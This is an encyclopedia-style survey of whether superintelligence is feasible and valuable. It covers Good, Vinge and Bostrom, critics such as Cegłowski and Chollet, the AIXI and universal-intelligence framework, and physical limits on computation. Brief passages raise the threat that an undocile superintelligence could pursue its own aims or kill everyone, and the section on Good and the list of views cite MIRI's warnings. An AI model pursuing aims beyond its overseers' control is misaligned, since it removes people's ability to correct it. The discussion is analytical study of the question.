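# Maximally Intelligent Superintelligence: Whether It Is Feasible Soon and What It Would Be Worth

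## The two questions and how they arose

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds humans, including large groups of experts, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The debate about it concerns two questions. The first, feasibility, is whether anyone can build such a system, and whether it could happen within years rather than generations. The second, value, is how much the system would achieve. Some writers expect machine intelligence to grow almost without limit and then to solve nearly any problem. Others think extra intelligence soon stops helping, because results also depend on evidence, computing power and slow work in the physical world.

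### AGI, superintelligence and the maximum

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system about as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) places it at the level of the median person. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Current models already outperform people at many tasks, so the first AGI would be superhuman at many of them from the start.

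Their bar for superintelligence is much higher. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and books of 2010, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The group is about as large as a whole research field or a big corporation. It is limited to 2010 technology because people with unlimited tools could first build a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem, so no machine would ever count as better than people. The system must also outperform such groups in virtually every field. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain. A single superintelligence may consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

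Older definitions were less demanding. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best individual human brains in practically every field. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not single intellects and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". His 2014 book *Superintelligence* also included groups. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describes his term "collective superintelligence" as meaning many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any present system.

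Some disagreements about superintelligence come from using different standards for it. Noah Smith (2026), in the economics newsletter Noahpinion, writes that AGI or superintelligence "is certainly here". He quotes a test from Clifford Sosin in which you talk for an hour to Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, then to your ten smartest friends, and judge which is smarter. A model could easily win that comparison and still be far less capable than a research field working for a decade. Genewein and colleagues treat even AGI as a future development.

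Neither bar is the maximum. Yudkowsky's encyclopedia entry *Superintelligent* (2016) separates "optimal" performance, which nothing could improve on, from "strongly superhuman" performance, which beats all humans by a wide margin. At tic-tac-toe, a superintelligence plays optimally and still cannot beat a competent person. Maximal intelligence, the upper bound over all tasks, has only been defined mathematically, as an agent called AIXI that no computer can run. A proof that nobody can build the maximum would therefore leave open whether people can build something far more intelligent than themselves.

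### From Good to Bostrom

The idea is older than the electronic computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) begins its timeline of the idea with Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". In the late 1940s John von Neumann argued that automata above a critical level of complexity can build machines more complex than themselves, while those below it can only build simpler ones. In 1951 Alan Turing thought that once machines began to think, they would probably soon outstrip human powers.

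The statistician I. J. Good made this into an explicit argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI at an ever faster pace. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He had already addressed the value of such machines in 1959, when he wrote that they would take over all the problems of science and technology.

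In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted Good's argument and put a new date on it. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He relied mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also distinguished two ideas that people still confuse: a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is a human-like mind running very fast, and a "strongly superhuman" mind, which thinks in ways that speed alone would not produce. A dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years might never arrive at one human insight. Vinge also described how his forecast could fail. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, the machines of the early 1990s might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Hardware progress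 would then level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work, and no runaway would follow.

Bostrom's 1998 paper made the case that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century. Bostrom estimated the brain's computing power from its roughly 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, each with some 5,000 synapses. Signals cross each synapse about 100 times a second and carry perhaps 5 bits, which comes to roughly 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had extrapolated from the retina to get 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. With processing power doubling every 12 to 18 months, the best supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. These dates are for hardware only. Bostrom expected the software to come from neuroscience, as researchers worked out how brains learn.

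Five years later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom turned to what such a machine would be worth. He found it "hard to think of any problem" that a superintelligence could not solve or help to solve. His examples included disease, poverty and environmental destruction, and he thought a superintelligence could halt or reverse ageing. He wrote that the first superintelligence would probably develop any technology people could already foresee, and do so quickly. He also thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take only days.

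Good's deadline passed without the machine he forecast. Vinge's is 2030 and Bostrom's is about 2033. Sceptical forecasts have also missed. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with strong records gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025.

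### The early critics

Bostrom's book brought the idea to a wide public and drew detailed replies. In a review of the book, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Ernest Davis (2014), a computer scientist at New York University, identified three of Bostrom's assumptions: that intelligence is a potentially unlimited quantity with a single value, that a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that great intelligence amounts to near omnipotence. Davis disputed the second because brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, yet the animals that had them gained no comparable power. A superintelligence might likewise be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but not correspondingly more powerful.

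Davis also argued that a machine running ten times as fast can do only what a slower one could do in ten times as long. That is right about what a machine can eventually solve, but a cure is worth much more to the people waiting for it if it comes in one year rather than ten.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a better-known rebuttal in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, published on his site, Idle Words. Despite his dismissive tone, he granted that thinking minds exist, that brains are ordinary matter, and that no known law caps intelligence at the human level. He said the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart, and that this was an empirical question nobody knows how to answer.

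Cegłowski's objections start after that point. He argued that intelligence does not guarantee control over other creatures, since Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats. Children need years of contact with the world before they can think well, he said, and a machine might too. He also said that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would take centuries to make a microchip, because the ability to make one is spread across a whole civilisation. Apart from these objections, he warned that belief in superintelligence looks like a religion, down to the promise of immortality.

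The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, replied point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). MIRI argued that a program with an internet connection can hire somebody to catch the cat. It also argued that copies of a program can pass a new skill to one another at once and can start from everything people have written down. MIRI answered the point about slow childhoods with the example of a doctor who sees twenty patients a day for twenty years. That doctor does about 100,000 consultations, roughly what Britain's National Health Service handles in 3.6 hours, so a system that learned from one year of the service's records would have the equivalent of fifty thousand years of practice. MIRI answered the comparison with religion by pointing out that many people had wrongly believed they could fly, and that anyone who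 bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost.

MIRI's argument about speed of learning is stronger than Cegłowski's, but his island argument is harder to answer. Copying a mind does not produce factories, and fifty thousand years of medical records contain only what doctors thought to measure. Another of Cegłowski's points has held up poorly. In 2016 he saw nothing in real AI systems that anyone could repeatedly tune to make them better at improving themselves. By November 2026 METR, a group that measures AI abilities, had found Anthropic's models improving at nearly twice their earlier rate. According to Williams, METR judged that most of the current acceleration was probably due to AI itself.

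### The argument in four premises

Williams reduces the optimistic view to three claims: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans, and those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. The third claim combines two steps, finding answers and acting on them. Separating them gives the following argument.

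1. Machine intelligence can rise far above the human level.
2. It will do so soon, within years or a decade or two.
3. Intelligence that high yields solutions to most of the problems people care about.
4. People or machines can carry those solutions out.

If all four premises hold, most human problems could be on their way to being solved within the lifetimes of people alive today. Premises 1 and 2 concern feasibility, and 3 and 4 concern value.

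Doubts about premise 1 often begin by questioning the idea of a single scale of intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper, argues that AI ability is uneven, so an excellent result on one kind of test does not justify assuming broad ability. For the same reason, a silly mistake does not prove a lack of general intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet raises a different doubt, that intelligence has an optimum. In a passage that Smith quotes, he compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder. Past some point the ball is nearly a sphere, and further work changes little.

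Premise 2 is about rates. AI can speed up research, but each further advance takes more effort. Genewein and colleagues describe these as competing trends and say it is hard to tell early on which will prevail. Someone who rejects only this premise still expects the benefits, but later.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge premise 3 by appealing to irreducible error, the part of a prediction error that no reasoner could remove with the evidence available. They think trained people are already close to that limit in many fields, and they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than them at forecasting elections. Premise 4 can fail even when the answer is known, because somebody still has to run the clinical trial, build the plant and get the permit before the answer can be used.

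One can therefore consistently accept that superintelligence is feasible and deny that it would be valuable. A machine might outthink every human institution and still be unable to predict an election result a year ahead or complete a ten-year trial in one year. Genewein and colleagues take superintelligence seriously, yet they write that it would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they do not treat a cure for ageing as assured. One can also consistently hold that superintelligence may be a century away, or beyond human engineering altogether, but would be enormously valuable if it came. Smith adds that even if human reasoning is already near its ceiling, which would make premise 1 false, AI could still be hugely productive because it can be copied at little cost and can handle vast amounts of data.

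The four premises do not include Good's condition that the machine be docile. They concern what a superintelligence could achieve, but a machine that could cure every disease might have other aims. Several of the people who rate superintelligence's abilities highest are also the most afraid of it.

### Who holds what

- Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think superintelligence is feasible and would be overwhelmingly powerful; their 2025 book argues that building it with anything like present methods would kill everyone.
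- The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", expects automated AI research to lead to superintelligence; Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved its forecasts slightly earlier.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to compress decades of progress in biology into a few years, though he also thinks physical and social limits restrain what intelligence can do alone.
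- Chollet holds that the smartest humans, with good tools, may already be near the optimum.
- Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology" that societies will absorb gradually.
- Smith thinks superhuman AI has arrived and has so far changed little, but expects large gains from its computer-like strengths.

### Late 2026

By the end of 2026, AI had found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software, and a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Since 2024, the length of software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling every three to four months. But Smith observed that year that most people still drove to work, sat in front of a computer and collected a paycheck much as before, and employment had not shifted significantly.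 The writer Ruxandra Teslo attributes this lack of change to governance and other frictions, which casts doubt on premise 4. Chollet's optimum would explain it through doubts about premises 1 and 3. It may also be too early to tell, since electricity and the internet each took decades to change how people live.

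## What it would mean to be maximally intelligent

Calling an agent maximally intelligent requires a scale of intelligence that has a top. The most developed scale comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared psychologists' definitions and found a common core: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned that phrase into a formula that gives every possible agent a single number.

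### The universal intelligence score

In this framework, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person. An environment is whatever the agent interacts with. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that shows how well the agent is doing, and the cycle repeats. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, then sees the coins and wins a dollar if the guess was right. Almost any game, test or job can take this form, because its goal can be set through the choice of rewards.

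The universal intelligence score adds up an agent's expected rewards in all environments, with more weight on the simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> · V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe, chance events included, and whose rewards never total more than 1.
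- Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> is the instruction to work out the rest of the formula for each environment in E and add up the results.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on which computer runs the program, and Legg and Hutter call the chosen computer the reference machine.
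- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter based them on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next. A longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests. An agent likewise scores higher on average under Legg and Hutter's measure by expecting simple patterns.

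A toy case with two agents and three environments shows how the sum works. One agent is a simple learner that keeps track of which actions have led to reward. The other is a specialist that plays perfect chess and otherwise acts at random. The complexities and rewards are invented, and real complexities would be much larger.

| Environment | K | Weight | Learner's expected reward | Specialist's expected reward |
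|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two buttons always pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Changing the action every turn pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Winning at chess pays | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 + 0 = 0.325. The specialist scores 0.5/4 + 0.5/8 + 1/1,024, or about 0.188. Perfect play in all three environments would score about 0.376. Chess adds almost nothing because its description is long. Legg and Hutter similarly rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic learning program, because Deep Blue fails at even trivial tasks outside chess.

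### How AIXI works

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence score. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and gives each one an initial probability of 2<sup>−K</sup>. After every observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so hypotheses that predicted the observation become more probable.

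The coin game shows the update with two hypotheses: either both coins are fair, or both have heads on each side. Suppose the trick coins take three more bits to describe, which makes fair coins eight times as likely at the start. AIXI guesses one head, the most common result with fair coins. Two heads come up. Fair coins do this a quarter of the time and trick coins always do it, so the odds in favour of fair coins fall from 8:1 to 2:1. Fair coins are still more likely, but AIXI changes its guess to two heads, because that now wins with probability 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/2, while a guess of one head wins with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

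Many tasks also require planning. For each possible action, AIXI works through every observation and reward that might follow, then every action it could take next, and so on to the end of its time horizon. It weights each possible future by the probability it currently assigns to that future, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Legg and Hutter illustrate the need for planning with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward every turn, while climbing gives nothing until the agent slides down. An agent that looks only one turn ahead never climbs, but one that looks two turns ahead finds that climbing and then sliding yields more than five times as much reward as resting twice. The designer still has to choose how much weight to give distant rewards relative to near ones, and Genewein and colleagues note that this choice has no uniquely correct answer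 for tasks with no end.

Trying an unfamiliar action may reveal a better source of reward. AIXI's planning step already counts the rewards that such a discovery would bring, so AIXI explores without a separate drive to do so. It stops experimenting once it no longer expects further information to bring enough reward.

### In what sense AIXI is optimal

No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments with the weights above. Its method of prediction also makes the fewest mistakes on the same kind of average, so it learns as much as possible from each observation. But other agents can beat it in particular environments. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and hands over each one if the player answers "yes". After twelve rounds, an intelligent player has good reason to say yes again, but in the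 thirteenth the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning method, so to compare it fairly with present AI, we should compare it with the way developers train a model, not with the finished model. A large network built for a particular set of tests may do better than AIXI on those tests, but as the set of tasks widens, AIXI with the same training data eventually overtakes it.

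Researchers once conjectured that, in any computable environment, AIXI would eventually act as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts why this is false: AIXI may never reach that level if its initial weights are badly chosen. Extra exploration can help. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe a modified agent that meets a weaker standard of long-run success, but it has to take actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can even meet that standard by falling into a trap where every action is equally bad, because no other choice would then do better.

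### Why nobody can build it

AIXI needs the complexity K of every environment, but no program can compute K. Confirming that a program is the shortest one with a given output requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and there is no general method to determine which ones do.

For some quantities that no program can compute, a program can still print successive guesses that eventually settle on the right answer. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that this is impossible for AIXI but possible for an agent whose expected reward falls short of AIXI's by no more than a small chosen amount. Even then, nobody watching the guesses could tell when they had settled.

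Leike and Hutter showed that, in theory, a simple lookup table could come as close to the maximum score as one likes. The table lists AIXI's action for every possible history up to a chosen number of turns. After that, any action will do, because later turns barely affect the score. With ten possible observations per turn, a table for twenty turns needs more than 10<sup>19</sup> entries, and there is no general procedure for working them out.

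A brute-force approximation would test all programs up to some length as hypotheses and search all plans up to some horizon. The work grows exponentially with both the length and the horizon. Each extra bit doubles the number of candidate programs, from about a thousand at 10 bits to a billion at 30 bits, and each new program starts with half the weight of those one bit shorter. In planning, an agent with four actions and ten possible observations faces 40 continuations every turn, or about 10<sup>16</sup> over ten turns. Genewein and colleagues conclude that brute force requires very rapidly growing computing power for only linear gains in intelligence.

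The score is hard to measure for the same reason. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating it by running an agent in many randomly generated environments, but Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that building a practical test from the measure "is not straightforward".

Cleverer approximations of AIXI need less computation. Genewein and colleagues suggest that present AI may already be such an approximation, because training a huge network to predict internet text resembles AIXI's search for short descriptions of the data, and developers can add planning on top. They think this is some reason to expect that current methods could reach superintelligence without meeting a fundamental theoretical barrier, but they call the argument incomplete. Physical limits on computation further restrict any approximation.

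### Objections to the score

The score depends on the reference machine. Changing the machine changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. This matters little for pure prediction, because the number of mistakes also changes only by a constant, but it can matter a great deal when comparing agents. Suppose the reference machine in the toy case had chess built in, so that chess took 1 bit to describe, the buttons 4 and the alternating task 5. The specialist would then score about 0.547 and the learner about 0.081, reversing their ranking.

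Leike and Hutter proved that an AIXI built on one reference machine can have nearly the lowest possible score on another, and that "do nothing" can have nearly the highest. For any rule of behaviour that a program can follow, they constructed a reference machine that gives high probability to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule, but gives zero reward forever once the agent breaks it. AIXI then follows the rule as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. It never discovers its error, because an agent that follows the rule sees exactly the same things whether or not breaking it would really end all reward. In a task of predicting random-looking bits, such an AIXI might get only a third of them right, fewer than by guessing at random.

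Legg and Hutter may have been right to expect that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents, but nobody has found a principled way to exclude perverse machines like these. One proposal is to allow only machines that can imitate an ordinary machine with a short translating program. But by Leike and Hutter's bounds, ten extra bits are enough for a machine whose AIXI obeys a given rule until its expected reward falls below one in a thousand. Also requiring a short translation in the other direction does not help much if the rule is simple. Leike and Hutter accept that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

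In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) argues that it is a mistake to treat software as a mind separate from the hardware that interprets it. He derives an upper bound on intelligent behaviour that does not rely on simplicity. But his bound applies to a fixed description of the system and treats all tasks as equally likely, so it still depends on how one describes and weights the tasks. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights.

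Another problem is that AIXI is not part of its own world. All its hypotheses are computable environments, and AIXI is not computable, so none of them can contain AIXI or another agent like it. A real machine runs on hardware that its actions can damage or improve, and it may have to deal with rivals as capable as itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment, so this gap in the original definition is probably not a reason to give up on a general theory.

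An average over all computable worlds may be a poor guide to performance in ours, which is the hardest objection for anyone who wants to draw practical conclusions. Most of those worlds contain nothing that people care about. Legg and Hutter themselves thought that a human might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also question whether humans are truly general and argue that AI should specialise. Genewein and colleagues suggest restricting the average to tasks that interest people now or will in the future, but a strict restriction would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal.

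Maximal intelligence therefore has a precise mathematical meaning once somebody has chosen the weights, but this definition provides no estimate of how far below the maximum people are.

### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet thinks humans are close to maximally intelligent, if intelligence means efficiency in acquiring skill. He proposed that definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which contrasted two traditions that treat intelligence as either a collection of skills or a general ability to learn. He argued that skill alone is a poor measure, since a developer can give a system skill by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of practice. His definition takes into account the range of tasks, what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. If two programs start with similar knowledge and reach the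 same level at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, they have the same skill, but the first is more intelligent.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole everyday notion reduces to it. The definition still leads to practical tests. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts the actions a system needs to solve an unfamiliar game-like environment on first contact. An AI beats the benchmark when its average efficiency across all the private environments matches or exceeds that of humans. Counting actions allows a direct comparison between people and machines, but it leaves out how much computing the machine does between moves.

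Chollet's definition is closer to the universal intelligence score than it first appears, because an agent that learns slowly loses reward while it learns and so also scores worse on Legg and Hutter's measure. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a blog post replying to Chollet, the software developer Alex Towell treats AIXI's method of prediction as the theoretical optimum for Chollet's kind of efficiency. If he is right, both definitions have an upper bound, and how far below it humans are is an open question.

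In a series of posts in March 2026, Chollet called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He granted that the smartest humans are not quite at the bound and that machines have greater speed, memory and recall, though he thinks people can get most of these advantages from tools. Smith recalls in Noahpinion that, a year before Chollet's posts, he had similarly suggested that people may already be near the maximum in a few abilities, such as finding patterns in sparse data. This would explain why the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman at mathematics but only sensible about everyday decisions such as where to have lunch.

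Chollet is right that a ratio of this kind has a ceiling, because a given body of evidence contains only so much information. But the existence of a ceiling doesn't show how close anyone is to it. No engine can be more than 100% efficient, yet engines differ greatly in how much fuel they waste. In his posts, as Smith quotes them, Chollet makes a comparison with a ball but doesn't measure how far anyone is from the ceiling.

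A small gain in the ratio can also make a large difference to results. A worker who gets each step of a task right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without error about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%. Long before Chollet's posts, Hutter suggested in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that among agents close to the maximum, a tiny lead on the scale might decide which survives or gains power, much as a split second decides a race.

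Towell objects that any optimum depends on the problems in question, citing the No Free Lunch theorem, under which no algorithm is best across all possible problems. But the theorem treats all problems alike, including those with no pattern to find. If some problems count for more than others, a best agent can exist, and AIXI is an example. Towell's stronger and more concrete argument is that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once, and writing things down does not let them see a pattern that involves hundreds of items together. Protein folding is a problem of this kind, and AlphaFold succeeded where decades of human effort with computers had not. People may therefore learn efficiently on the problems their ancestors faced but poorly on others. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is one of people's tools, because people built it.

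### Whether there is a single scale

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that intelligence is not well defined, especially as a comparison between species, and cannot be measured on a single scale. In their view, the effects of AI depend on power. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but knowledge and technology have given them the power to alter the planet's climate. By that standard, people today are already "superintelligent" compared with people before technology. Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI should be compared with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people.

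The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that some comparisons of intelligence are clear even though intelligence is hard to define. It borrows an analogy from *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), an April Fools' paper that offers seven arguments that no machine can ever be larger than a human. Size is also hard to define. A snake twelve metres long and fifteen centimetres wide is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, and a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than the train. But a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Likewise, the AI Futures Project grants that nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew.

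The reply works against the claim that comparisons of intelligence are meaningless, because when one agent does better at every task, the ranking does not depend on how the tasks are weighted. But one agent can do better at every task only if the set of tasks is limited. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent outperforms another in every computable environment, since for any agent one can construct an environment that rewards its choices and punishes different ones. A superintelligence that outperforms people in virtually every field they care about can therefore be ranked above them without a single scale, but ranking an agent as maximally intelligent would require one.

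The joke does not answer the point about power. A jumbo jet cannot take off without fuel and a runway, whatever its size, and a very intelligent system may likewise lack the means to act. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess, a person working with an AI can hardly do better than defer to it. If most fields became like chess, people using AI would no longer have an advantage over AI alone, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to happen in few fields.

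### Are humans near the bound?

In 2012, Hutter asked whether intelligence has an upper limit. He first imagined a world where the only activity is tic-tac-toe. Intelligence there has a clear maximum, which ordinary people reach, and faster computers would not raise it. In a world of chess, a perfect strategy also exists, but finding it by searching every line of play is infeasible, so players can only get closer to it. Hutter thought the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player but probably not a perfect Go player.

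Whether people can reach the best possible performance in a game depends on whether the best strategy is simple enough for a person to find. People can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly. In Go, AlphaGo surpassed professionals even though generations of them had studied the game, which shows that experts who have stopped improving are not necessarily near the best possible performance. Optimists often cite games like Go to argue that human ability is no natural ceiling, but that is not true of every game.

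Narayanan and Kapoor consider games a misleading guide for another reason. Machines win at chess largely because they calculate fast, which is not an advantage in most real tasks. Games also have exact rules and a clear result, and a program can easily play millions of them. In fields such as forecasting, Narayanan and Kapoor think human performance is close to the limit set by irreducible error.

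The AI Futures Project accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason for them to lie at the human level. Evolution on the African savannah did not select for the best possible performance at modern tasks. In field after field, someone better, or someone with better methods, has surpassed the person who seemed to mark the limit of human talent. The group compares treating the current best as the maximum to learning that the fastest human runs at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this is the speed of light.

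Mathematics offers a test outside games. Smith reports that in 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem, and that Tao used AI to help him understand the solution. At about the same time, AI solved an important open question in quantum cryptography. Generations of mathematicians had struggled with the Jacobian conjecture, so human mathematics was evidently not close to its limit. As in games, though, a computer can check a proof without waiting for evidence from the physical world. These results make a general ceiling at the human level implausible, but they do not show how much better than humans AI could be where evidence is scarce or feedback is slow.

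Hutter also noted that behaviour once dismissed as irrational often turns out to be sensible once the person's real goal is known, so people may be better at achieving their goals than they look. If people are already near the bound, even machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people but still comprehensible to them. Hutter doubted that people are so close, though he could not rule it out. Dogs are more intelligent than worms and people are more intelligent than dogs, and he saw no good argument that the progression should end with humans.

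## What physics and hard problems put beyond any computer

Physics sets a minimum on the energy any computer uses for a computation and a maximum on its speed and memory, and the speed of light delays messages between a computer's parts. Mathematics also limits computers, because some problems take so many steps that no realistic increase in speed would make it possible to solve them. If either kind of limit were close to the human level, machines could not become much more intelligent than humans, and the first premise of the optimistic argument would be false.

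### The minimum energy of a computation

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69. Erasing a bit means setting a memory cell to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, and the disorder that the cell loses has to reappear as heat in its surroundings. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit.

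A data centre that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, could therefore make at most 10<sup>9</sup> ÷ (2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup>), or 3.5 × 10<sup>29</sup>, erasures a second. For comparison, Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, does roughly 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second on 16-bit numbers and uses 700 watts. One gigawatt would run 1.4 million of these chips, leaving aside the power for cooling. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so the same power would supply 50 million brains. Moravec's and Bostrom's estimates for one brain range from 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second.

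| What one gigawatt would run | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| H100 chips | 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Human brains | 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| A computer at the Landauer limit, at 1,000 erasures per operation | 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

The comparison is rough, because a signal between neurons is not a 16-bit multiplication and 1,000 erasures is only a plausible guess. On these numbers, chips could become about 240,000 times more efficient before they reached the physical limit. The brain is more efficient than the chip but still falls short of the limit by a factor of between 70 and 70,000.

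The limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use less energy, though it would have to run slowly and store a great deal of data.

### Speed, memory and distance

Quantum mechanics limits how fast anything can change. Under the Margolus–Levitin limit, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/(2E) seconds to change into a fully distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds. The philosopher and futurist Anders Sandberg reports in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could perform 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second if it turned all its mass into energy for computing. Hans Bremermann had reached a similar figure in the 1960s, about 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits a second for each kilogram.

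The Bekenstein bound limits memory by capping the information in a region at a fixed multiple of its radius times the energy inside it. For the same computer, the cap is about 10<sup>42</sup> bits. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that the computer's contents could in practice store less, about 10<sup>31</sup> bits. Nobody could build this machine from familiar materials, since its contents would resemble a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang.

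The limits for ordinary matter are much tighter. Above roughly 10<sup>15</sup> changes of state a second, the energy involved exceeds that of chemical bonds, and the device breaks apart. Sandberg estimates that current computers switch about 100,000 times more slowly than that. Molecular memory can probably store at most about one bit per atom.

Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond and 300 nanometres in a femtosecond, so the parts of a very fast computer must be very close together. A message sent through optical fibre to the other side of the Earth takes nearly a tenth of a second, during which a one-gigahertz chip completes almost 100 million cycles. A superintelligence spread over several continents would therefore work more like an organisation with branches than a single fast mind.

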